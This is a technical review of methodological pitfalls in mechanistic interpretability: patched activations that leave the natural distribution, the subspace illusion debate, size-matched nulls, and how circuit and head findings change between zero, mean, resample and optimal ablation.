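*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a geometric example to explain why patches often leave the natural distribution. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ lie on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. The paper proves that swaps like this always stay within the natural set only if every coordinate can vary independently. The same reasoning applies to groups of coordinates, so if a head's output varies together with the rest of the network's state, some patches of that head will create a combination that no input produces.

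They also measured the problem in language models, using three common methods. The first is steering with the average difference between two conditions. The second replaces an activation with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds each activation from a small number of features. The third is a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find directions whose values the experimenter can swap between prompts to change the output as a hypothesis predicts. For each method, they compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The distance was always larger than the baseline distance between two sets of natural activations. They note that this does not by itself invalidate any of the methods.

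Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim. If an intervention adds an unnatural part $v$ to an activation $h$, and the next weight matrix $W$ maps $v$ to zero, then $W(h + v) = Wh$ and nothing after that matrix changes. This divergence would not affect a claim about the layer's output, but it could affect a claim about what individual weights contribute to that output.

Grant and colleagues built a small network to show the harmful kind. It sums the outputs of three units, each of which is zero unless the unit's input is positive, and classifies the input as class A if the total is above zero. The natural activations are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The class A mean minus the class B mean is therefore $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The table shows the result of adding this vector to the class B activations.

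| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Class B, second, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes both answers to class A, as intended. In the first case, however, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural activations. Unit 3 responds because the fourth coordinate has become −0.5, a value it never takes naturally. An experimenter who looked only at the output would think the vector had reproduced the network's usual way of recognising class A.

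Grant and colleagues suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest point between natural class A activations and checking whether the effect survives. Here the effect disappears, and they take this as confirmation that the unnatural state caused it. But both patched activations move to the same point, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, which is the average of the two class A activations and where the network's total is zero. The check would therefore reject any patch that landed near the class average, whichever unit carried the effect. An average of natural activations may not be natural, which is also a concern for mean ablation.

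An unnatural state can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the output also depends on a context value. The first patched activation gives class A when this value is below 0.75, but gives a third class, C, when it is between 0.75 and 1. No natural activation gives class C in that range. An experimenter who tested only context values below 0.75 would not detect that the patched state was unnatural.

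Grant and colleagues partly remedied this by changing the loss used in DAS. Ordinary DAS optimises only for the desired output. The new loss instead penalises a patched activation for differing in length or angle from the average of the natural activations that encode what the patched one is supposed to encode. On synthetic data with ten classes, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the patches still produced the predicted answer more than 99% of the time. The resulting directions also worked better on groups of classes left out of the search. Adding a similar penalty to ordinary DAS reduced divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering accuracy, provided the penalty had a small weight. However, a patched activation close to natural ones can still activate a hidden unit, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful divergence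 from harmless.

### The subspace illusion

Patching along one direction can produce an effect even when patching the whole component that contains the direction does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens. To patch along a unit vector $v$ from run A into run B, the experimenter replaces only the part of B's activation that lies along $v$:

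$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

The patch can change the output only if the two runs have different values along $v$, and only if moving the activation along $v$ affects later layers. These two properties can come from separate directions. A disconnected direction has different values in the two runs, but later layers ignore it. A dormant direction has about the same value in both runs, but would change the output if something moved the activation along it. Makelov and colleagues combined the two:

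$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

On a graph with the disconnected direction as the horizontal axis and the dormant direction as the vertical axis, $v$ is the diagonal. Suppose run A lies at $(-1, 0)$ and run B at $(1, 0)$. The patch adds the part of A along $v$, $(-0.5, -0.5)$, to the part of B perpendicular to $v$, $(0.5, -0.5)$, which gives $(0, -1)$. The two runs differ only in the disconnected direction, which does not affect the output, but the patch turns that difference into a shift in the dormant direction, which does.

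Makelov and colleagues demonstrate the result in a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units take the values $(x, 0, x)$. The network adds twice the second unit to the third, so the output equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. The table shows patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1.

| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
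|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | **5** |
| First and second units entirely | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The diagonal patch works as well as patching the unit that carries the signal. Patching the first two units entirely does nothing, because the second unit is also zero in the other run. Similarly, patching one direction inside an MLP layer can have an effect even though patching the whole layer has none, because the full patch gives every dormant direction its usual value.

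Makelov and colleagues found a similar case on IOI in GPT-2 small. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the Name Mover Heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between these two groups of heads but contributes little to the task. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in the MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Patching along either direction should make the network treat the names as having swapped places, and so choose the wrong one. A 100% fall in the logit difference would leave the network with no average preference between the names, and a larger fall would make it favour the wrong name.

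| What the experimenter patches | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

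Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminates most of its effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The three patches to the residual stream have much more similar effects. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later component, so for this comparison the disconnected part means the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three Name Mover Heads.

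This artefact can easily arise in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, the MLP's hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so the output matrix discards at least three quarters of the hidden space. Information in the residual stream also enters the MLP and affects its hidden activation, including in the discarded dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream instead, because earlier components can affect later layers only through it.

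### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so even a faithful direction may have a disconnected part. They consider such directions facts about the network's geometry that interpretability methods ought to discover.

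To show that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, they try it on the third unit of the three-unit network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves the vector $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, patching with this vector keeps only 20% of the effect and gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line the vector spans, so the experimenter must first rescale the vector to length 1. The hidden units then become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading diagonal also passes, because the network has a single output and the connected part of every direction lies along the same line. We therefore can't tell from the three-unit network whether the test works.

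Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the evidence from language models. The MLP direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% but changed only 4.2% of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. A large percentage fall can also be a tiny change in probability if the network barely preferred one answer to begin with. Makelov and colleagues had argued for their metric because several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each moved the logit difference by half would reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, because it fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than make the network return the other answer, and it probably would not work on other facts.

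The two groups agree about what the MLP does in the untouched network. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, patches in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the predicted answer 70% of the time, while patches in the MLP produced it 4% of the time. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions.

They disagree about how to describe the direction that DAS finds there. In the three-unit network, the two diagonals of the first two units contribute $+x$ and $-x$ to the output, and the third unit contributes another $x$. One can say that the first two units do nothing, or that they contain two copies of the signal that cancel out. Wu and colleagues consider the second description legitimate. Makelov and colleagues accept that the choice is a matter of convention in this network, but they think cancellation is unlikely in real MLP layers, because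 it would have to be almost exact and occur in many layers. The result with random weights is the best evidence for their view, since training cannot have put the feature into those weights.

Grant and colleagues, whose co-author Christopher Potts also worked on the reply, later treated the case as another example of divergence. A dormant direction hardly varies across natural inputs, so any patch that moves the activation far along it creates an unnatural state. This description avoids the question of whether the effect is an illusion. Experimenters can instead measure how far the patch moves the activation along directions that barely vary on natural inputs.

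### When any disturbance will do

An intervention may also work because it disrupts the network, regardless of the information it supplies. *Selection-Aware Diagnostics for Chain-of-Thought Answer Hijacking* (Tai, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested this on school mathematics problems. Tai added misleading text to each problem, such as worked examples with wrong answers, and kept only the problems where this turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Tai then patched one layer as the model produced the first token of its response, replacing that layer's activation with the activation from the same problem without the misleading text.

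If the clean activation restores the right answer because of the information it holds, patching in noise instead should not restore it. Tai therefore compared the clean activation with random noise with the same spread as clean activations, with zeros, and with a clean activation from a layer half as deep. The table shows how often each patch restored the right answer.

| Model and misleading text | Problems | Clean | Random | Zero | Other layer |
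|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong examples | 15 | 40% | 53% | 47% | 13% |
| Llama3-8B, wrong examples | 30 | 63% | 23% | 37% | 10% |
| Llama3-8B, misleading puzzle | 60 | 38% | 47% | 33% | 57% |

In the first setting, Tai found no clear difference between clean, random and zero patches. But the test used only 15 problems, and the 95% interval for the clean patch runs from 20% to 64%, so the patches may still differ in effectiveness. The figures are also unstable, as the result for the patch from another layer rose from 13% to 40% in a repeat on the same problems. In the second setting, the clean patch did much better than noise, so the content of the activation mattered there.

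The first result may occur because the patch interrupts the influence of the misleading text, and the model then solves the problem from the question, which is still available in the earlier tokens. An experimenter who tried only the clean patch might conclude that the layer stores the correct reasoning.

But Tai's noise does not control for the size of the disturbance. A clean activation is probably closer than random noise to the activation it replaces, so the random patch may disturb the network more. A matched null fixes this by making the control from the intervention itself.

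*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* shows how to build one. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba layers, which process parts of the image in sequence. Mean-ablating a block with output $x$ and average output $\bar{x}$ amounts to adding $\Delta = \bar{x} - x$. The researchers built two nulls from this difference:

- **Shuffled null.** They add the same numbers in a different order, using one fixed reordering for all images and positions. If $\Delta$ were $(3, -1, 0, 2)$, the null might add $(0, 3, 2, -1)$.
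- **Sign-flip null.** They randomly reverse the signs of some numbers but leave them in place, so the null might add $(3, 1, 0, -2)$.

Both nulls enter the network at the same point as the real ablation and have the same length, but are no longer aligned with what the block computed. The sign-flip null also preserves the size of the change in each coordinate. This matters in networks where a few coordinates are normally much larger than the rest, because shuffling can move a large number into a coordinate that is normally small. However, the sign-flip null differs less from the real ablation, since about half of its coordinates keep their original sign.

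If the real ablation does more damage than its shuffled null, the extra damage depends on the block's content. On 50,000 images, ablating single blocks of the smallest MambaVision model lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The real ablations differed from their shuffled nulls by an average of −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. The damage depended more on where the disturbance entered the network. A disturbance at one block lowered accuracy by 0.58 points, while one of about the same relative size at another block lowered it by 0.08.

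The test would be useless if the null always matched the real ablation, so the researchers ran the same test on two attention-only image classifiers as positive controls. Ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, which shows that the test can detect content.

They also complicate the result for MambaVision. Its blocks do so little damage that the difference between real and null damage could hardly have been large. As a share of total damage, where 0 means that the nulls reproduce the damage of every block, the content effect was 0.20 in the smallest MambaVision model, close to the 0.24 in Swin-T and far below the 0.91 in DeiT-Small. When damage was measured by how far the correct class fell in the model's ranking, the smallest MambaVision model had a lower content share than either control.

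A null can itself push the network into an unnatural state. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled null caused a drop of 10.1 points, while the real ablation caused a drop of only 1.4. The result also depends on the choice of shuffle. In the first block of Swin-T, the estimated content effect was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 when averaged over ten.

When the experimenter intervenes on several components, the null must also preserve how their changes line up, because aligned changes add up in the residual stream. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating all six attention blocks together caused a drop of 20.6 points, while a null that used the same shuffle for every block in a stage caused a drop of 7.8. The content of these blocks therefore matters a great deal as a group, even though ablating one block at a time barely shows it.

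A matched null of this kind would not detect the subspace illusion. A random direction of the same length would probably have little effect, so the misleading direction would easily outperform it. The control also has to match how the experimenter found the direction, for example by repeating the search in a network that cannot have learned the feature. Makelov and colleagues did this in their random-weight experiment, and the search still succeeded.

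### Which interventions share a weakness?

An experimenter who suspects that the misleading diagonal in the three-unit network is an artefact might try a second intervention. Erasing the diagonal changes the hidden units from $(x, 0, x)$ to $(x/2, -x/2, x)$, and the output becomes zero for every input. Steering further along the diagonal steadily raises the output. Patching, erasing and steering would therefore all support the claim that the diagonal carries the signal, but only because all three move the dormant unit. Setting the first two units to zero, or to their averages, would leave the output unchanged, which would show that the untouched network does not rely on the diagonal.

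The table shows which interventions can produce each artefact. Some entries come from the experiments above, and others follow from how the intervention works. Two interventions share a weakness if both can produce the same artefact.

| Intervention | Unnatural state | Dormant direction | Generic disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or resample a whole component | Partly: natural value, possibly unnatural combination | Little: keeps its usual value | Yes |
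| Mean-ablate a whole component | Partly: the average may match no input | Little: keeps its usual value | Yes |
| Zero-ablate a whole component | Yes | Partly: its usual value may not be zero | Yes |
| Add Gaussian noise to the input | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Patch one direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Erase one direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Steer along one direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit weights to remove one direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

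Some pairs of interventions provide almost no independent check. Khemais's equivalence proof shows that a patch and a weight edit share every artefact if they remove the same directions from one component's output. Patching one direction and then the whole component is a much better check for dormant directions.

No pair in the table can rule out generic disruption without a matched null. In the smallest MambaVision model, mean ablation and resample ablation ranked the 12 blocks almost identically (correlation 0.96). But the shuffled nulls produced a similar ranking (correlation 0.83 with mean ablation), so much of the agreement probably reflects which parts of the network are easiest to disturb, rather than the importance of what each block computes.

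## Do findings survive a change of replacement value or corruption method?

The smallest change of intervention keeps the same operation and changes only the replacement value or the corruption method. For example, an experimenter might overwrite a component with its average instead of zeros, or restore clean values to a run whose prompt was corrupted in a different way. Findings about large groups of components have usually survived such changes, but circuit scores and claims about single heads often have not.

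### Noise or swapped words

Zhang and Nanda made the first systematic comparison of this kind. They corrupted the prompt either by swapping a key word for a similar one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in", or by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors.

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL retrieves facts in its early-to-middle MLP layers while processing the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda tested this well-known claim by restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time on 145 pairs of prompts. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but swapped words gave hardly any. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was still two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. The pattern reversed on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter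 model, where swapped words gave the sharper peak.

They also searched for the IOI heads in GPT-2 small, corrupting the second mention of the repeated name. Using the probability of the correct name as the metric, they detected one of the three Name Mover Heads when they swapped words and none when they added noise. They also detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Mover Heads away from the repeated name, with swapped words and two with noise. But with noise they found both Negative Name Mover Heads, which make the correct answer less likely, and with swapped words only one. Swapping had already reduced the correct name's probability to 0.03, so a harmful head could not lower it much further.

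Every head on these lists belongs to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, so the two methods differed mainly in which members they missed. The choice of which token to corrupt mattered more, because almost every technique found all three Name Mover Heads when Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the two names in the first clause.

The effect of one head, 0.10, changed sign with the corruption method. This head helps the model detect a repeated name, but it appeared to make the answer worse under noise, though never when words were swapped. It is in the first layer, where it reads the noised vectors directly, and its usual attention pattern largely disappeared in the noised run.

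Noise also disrupted later layers. The Name Mover Heads still focused on one name when the names were swapped, but under noise they split their attention between the two, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads recovered all of the lost logit difference after a swap (a fraction of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it after noise, so noise had evidently damaged something besides the signal these heads carry. Zhang and Nanda call their evidence for off-distribution behaviour tentative, and recommend swapping words wherever a suitable pair exists.

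Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, replaced the subject's token vectors with a constant found by optimisation, then restored attention layers in GPT-2 XL, again five at a time. At the last token of the prompt, the largest recovered share of the correct answer's probability was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. Noise therefore made attention effects look more spread out than the constant did, although it had made MLP effects look more concentrated than swapped words did.

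The peak is higher partly because Li and Janson optimised the constant to make restoring each component work as well as possible. That does not explain the low values in the middle layers, since the same optimisation pushes those values up too.

### Scoring a circuit under another ablation

To test a whole circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. They call the result faithfulness. For IOI, Wang and colleagues computed

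$$\text{faithfulness} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{circuit}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{full model}}}$$

and obtained 87%, using mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the same circuit again under other reasonable choices.

Replacing the means with values from individual sentences lowered the score. The difference was statistically significant for ablations of whole components, but not for ablations of the connections between them. With mean ablation, the score also rose with the number of sentences averaged. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven for each sentence template.

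Other choices moved the score further. Ablating connections instead of components pushed the median well above 100%, which means the circuit scored the correct name above the wrong one by a wider margin than the full model did. Some scores fell below 0%, which means the circuit scored the wrong name higher. These choices also change how much of the network is ablated, so they do not isolate the effect of the replacement value.

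A circuit for recalling athletes' sports in Pythia-2.8B isolates that effect better. The model chooses between three sports, so replacing every activation with its mean reduces it to guessing, with about 33% accuracy. Replacing every activation with one from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0% accuracy, because the activations now strongly support a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0% under this second method. That score shows that the model favored the wrong answer, but the circuit may still have carried some information about the right one.

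Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation can determine which components belong to the circuit. They studied a Tracr model that reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in this model carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact and zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the connection only under zero ablation.

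This had already caused confusion when Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on resampling but scored them against a reference circuit based on zero ablation. All three appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored connection-level versions of the algorithms against a reference circuit based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

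They conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task." In IOI, zero ablation also tests the parts of the network that recognise that the next word should be a name, while mean ablation leaves that information in place. The argument is convincing for the Tracr model, because anyone can read the program and predict which connections the model needs under each ablation. Nobody has such a program for a trained network, so a difference in task is only a hypothesis about why two scores disagree, and it has to be tested separately.

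*Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit that decides whether a model continues a passage from memory. The circuit uses 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, and scored 0.95 out of 1 when the replacement values came from prompt pairs made for the study. It scored poorly in both patching directions when they were zeros or dataset averages. The study attributes the low scores to unnatural activations, but the scores also fit another explanation. Prompt pairs reveal only what differs between two prompts, so the circuit may leave out the general language processing that both prompts need. Zeros remove that processing, and a broad average may not preserve enough of it.

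*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines a circuit as patching-robust if it remains faithful for every value that the components outside it could take over a specified range of inputs. The paper tries to prove this mathematically, which is stricter than sampling a few values. If the proof succeeds, the circuit is faithful under any replacement value those components could take over that input range, though zero may not be one of them.

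### How much damage does the inserted value do?

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can reduce a model's performance. Deletion removes information that later layers need. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model processes the input as if it were a different one or enters a state that never occurred in training.

Their example is a classifier with two possible inputs that relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is removed, the model can at best give each label a probability of 0.5. If the component instead receives its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong label a probability of 1. The loss is about 0.69 in the first case and infinite in the second, although both interventions remove the same information.

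To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x; a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output on input $x$, $M(x; a)$ is its output when the component has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between them. Zero, mean and resample ablation all insert a value that is independent of the current input, which removes all the information the component carried about that input. None of them can do less damage than the best constant, $a^*$, because the average damage over several constants cannot be lower than the damage from the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any damage beyond that of $a^*$ to spoofing.

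The experiment covered all 156 attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on IOI. The table gives the average loss, the share of the loss that remained for the median component when the optimal constant was used instead, and the rank correlation with counterfactual ablation. Counterfactual ablation takes its replacement values from the same sentence with unrelated names.

| Replacement value | Average loss | Share remaining with optimal constant | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
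|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from another IOI sentence | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI sentences | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Mean over sentences with unrelated names | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Same sentence with unrelated names | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did nine times as much damage as the optimal constant, resampling almost six times as much, and mean ablation three times as much. The average losses of these three common methods differ much less than those ratios, ranging from 0.041 to 0.058. Zero ablation differs from the other two mainly in how it ranks the components.

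In the last two rows, the counterfactual and the optimal constant do similar damage for the median component, but the counterfactual's average loss is more than eight times as high. The difference must therefore come from a minority of components with large effects, which are the ones researchers usually want to explain.

The optimal constant is not neutral either, because it is optimised for the task and can supply whatever all the prompts have in common, such as the information that a name comes next. It is suited to testing whether a component carries information that varies between prompts, but it could badly understate how much the network depends on the component's constant output.

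The choice of ablation method also changes how good the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand appears to be. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, a search algorithm found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less loss than the hand-built circuit. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss, so the hand-built circuit looked close to the best available. Li and Janson argue that this supports their method, because such careful manual work had probably found the important components. That is reasonable, but the argument assumes that the circuit is good, so the result can't also be used as evidence for the circuit.

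### Repeating a whole study with mean ablation

Li and Subramani (2026) report the largest check of a study's own conclusions in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, mainly to find out whether a task's circuit is specific to that task.

Li and Subramani built circuits either from whole components (attention heads and MLPs) or from individual MLP neurons. They selected the members using EAP-IG and RelP, two methods that use gradients to approximate the effect of patching. They then zeroed each circuit and measured its necessity and specificity gap. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses from zeroing the circuit than from zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy. The specificity gap is how much more performance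 on a task drops, in percentage points, from zeroing its own circuit than from zeroing another task's circuit. They repeated these tests by replacing each activation with its mean over the task's corrupted prompts instead of with zero.

| Circuits | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
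| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The main conclusion held under both zero and mean ablation. Circuits made of neurons are much more specific to their tasks than circuits made of whole components. The accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for component circuits, and at 0.86 (EAP-IG) or 0.80 (RelP) for neuron circuits.

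The fact that certain tasks break easily under any ablation could explain some of that agreement, but it cannot explain all of it. Necessity, which subtracts the damage from ablating a random set, also had a correlation of at least 0.91 between the two ablations for component circuits.

Individual figures changed more than the averages. The specificity gap for EAP-IG neuron circuits in Llama-3.2-3B rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points, and necessity for RelP neuron circuits in the instruction-tuned version of the same model fell from 0.49 to 0.36. A few component-level gaps changed sign, such as one in Qwen3-4B that went from −1.0 to 3.5 points, but gaps this small are weak evidence either way.

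Li and Subramani found each circuit once and changed only the ablation in the final test. Their results show that the circuits remain important under mean ablation, but not that a search based on mean ablation would have found the same circuits.

### A head that mattered only under zero ablation

In a small independent experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, a claim about a single attention head held up poorly. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features on the residual stream after layer 12, then looked for features that respond to repetition. The test used 2,000 artificial sequences in which token A is followed by B and then appears again after a short gap, at which point the model should predict B. The highest-scoring feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase.

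The experimenter ablated the heads of layer 12 one at a time to find out which head drives this feature. The table shows how the feature's activation changed.

| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Zero ablation seemed to show that head 3 drives the feature, but under mean ablation no head lowered it. More zero-ablation data would not have exposed the problem, because the confidence intervals for heads 3 and 6 already did not overlap. A different feature, which responds to parallel or repeated phrasing, fell by about 30% under both methods when the experimenter ablated head 6.

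The experimenter argues that zeroing a head has unpredictable effects because no head outputs exactly zero in training. The other results fit this explanation poorly. Zeroing head 2 did not change the repetition feature, while mean ablation, supposedly the gentler method, raised it by 14%. For the other feature, zeroing head 6 and mean-ablating it gave consistent results. An unnatural value is evidently not enough by itself to produce a misleading result.

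Alternatively, the two ablations may measure different things. Mean ablation removes only the part of a head's output that varies with the input, while zero ablation also removes the constant part. Removing both parts of head 3's output reduced the feature's activation to 43% of normal, but keeping the constant part left it at 107%. So the constant part accounts for the whole effect of zeroing head 3, and the varying part has no detectable effect in this test.

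Whether head 3 drives the feature then depends on what the constant part contains. The experimenter averaged over the test sequences, all of which end with a repeated token. If the experimenter averaged separately at each position, the mean at the last position would include any repetition signal that head 3 always produces there. Mean ablation would preserve this signal, so head 3 could still be driving the feature. If the experimenter averaged over all positions together, the mean would dilute the signal, and the result would count against head 3 driving the feature. Averaging over sequences without a repeated token would distinguish these possibilities. The experimenter already had matched control sequences, and Wang and colleagues had chosen their reference sentences for IOI on the same principle.

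Evidence from other models supports the idea that the average matters. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) ablated the 1% of residual-stream units that responded most to each of 67 grammatical phenomena. In five of their seven models, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in a Gemma model and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Agreement was high where the units' average activations were close to zero, since the two ablations then insert nearly the same value. But this does not rule out the off-distribution explanation, because zero is also a more natural value for such units.

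The Gemma experiment allows a more direct test. Only the MLP and normalisation of layer 12 lie between head 3 and the feature, so the experimenter could calculate how much the head's average output adds to the feature without ablating anything. If it adds a lot, the 57% drop is what removing it should cause. If it adds little, setting the head's output to zero probably caused an unusual response. Until someone checks, the different-questions explanation better fits the results for the four heads and the second feature, though both effects may be present.

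A more basic check is whether the code ablates the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows that a natural way to program a head ablation fails this check. The attention block mixes the outputs of its heads before returning them, so zeroing a slice of the returned vector removes part of every head's contribution. On a copying task, the effects of this faulty method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods' top five heads did not overlap. The code excerpt published with the Gemma experiment selects by head from the attention block's output, which normally has no separate entry for each head, so it is unclear exactly what the experimenter ablated.

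The experiment covers one layer of one model, uses artificial sequences and does not include resample ablation. The zero and mean figures come from a single autoencoder. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of ablation can reverse a claim about one head, but it does not show how often this happens.

### Which kinds of claim hold up best?

Claims that a selected group of components matters more than a random group hold up best when the replacement value or corruption method changes. Li and Subramani's results support this, as does *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested five heads selected for school mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B. Zero ablation of these heads lowered accuracy by 40.6 points and mean ablation lowered it by 36.3, while zeroing five random heads lowered it by about 6. The slightly smaller effect of mean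 ablation is expected if the study chose the heads for their effect when zeroed.

Rankings of all the components are fairly stable unless zero ablation is one of the methods compared. In Li and Janson's data, mean and resample ablation each had a rank correlation of about 0.83 with the counterfactual method, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation. Even 0.59 is far above the correlation of 0.10 between denoising and noising in GPT-2 XL, so changing the replacement value can affect a ranking much less than changing the patching direction. The top few components can still change rank when the correlation across all 156 is high.

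The sign of an effect sometimes survives a change of ablation, but even a large effect can flip. Guo and colleagues found that swapping the first MLP's output in GPT-2 small did more damage than ablating it, whether they ablated it with zeros or with its mean. The same held for the other component they examined closely. But the effect of head 0.10 changed sign under noise, and the effect of head 3 in Gemma-2-2B went from large and negative to small and positive.

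Magnitudes transfer less well. Agreement was close in Llama-3.1-8B, but in GPT-2 small the choice of replacement value changed the median component's loss by a factor of three to nine relative to the optimal constant. A figure such as "this head accounts for 40% of the effect" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value and, if that value is a mean, which inputs were averaged.

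Circuit membership survives these changes least often. In the Tracr model, it changes with the type of ablation even though the program is fully known. In trained models, the selection method alone can change most of a circuit. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP selected for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

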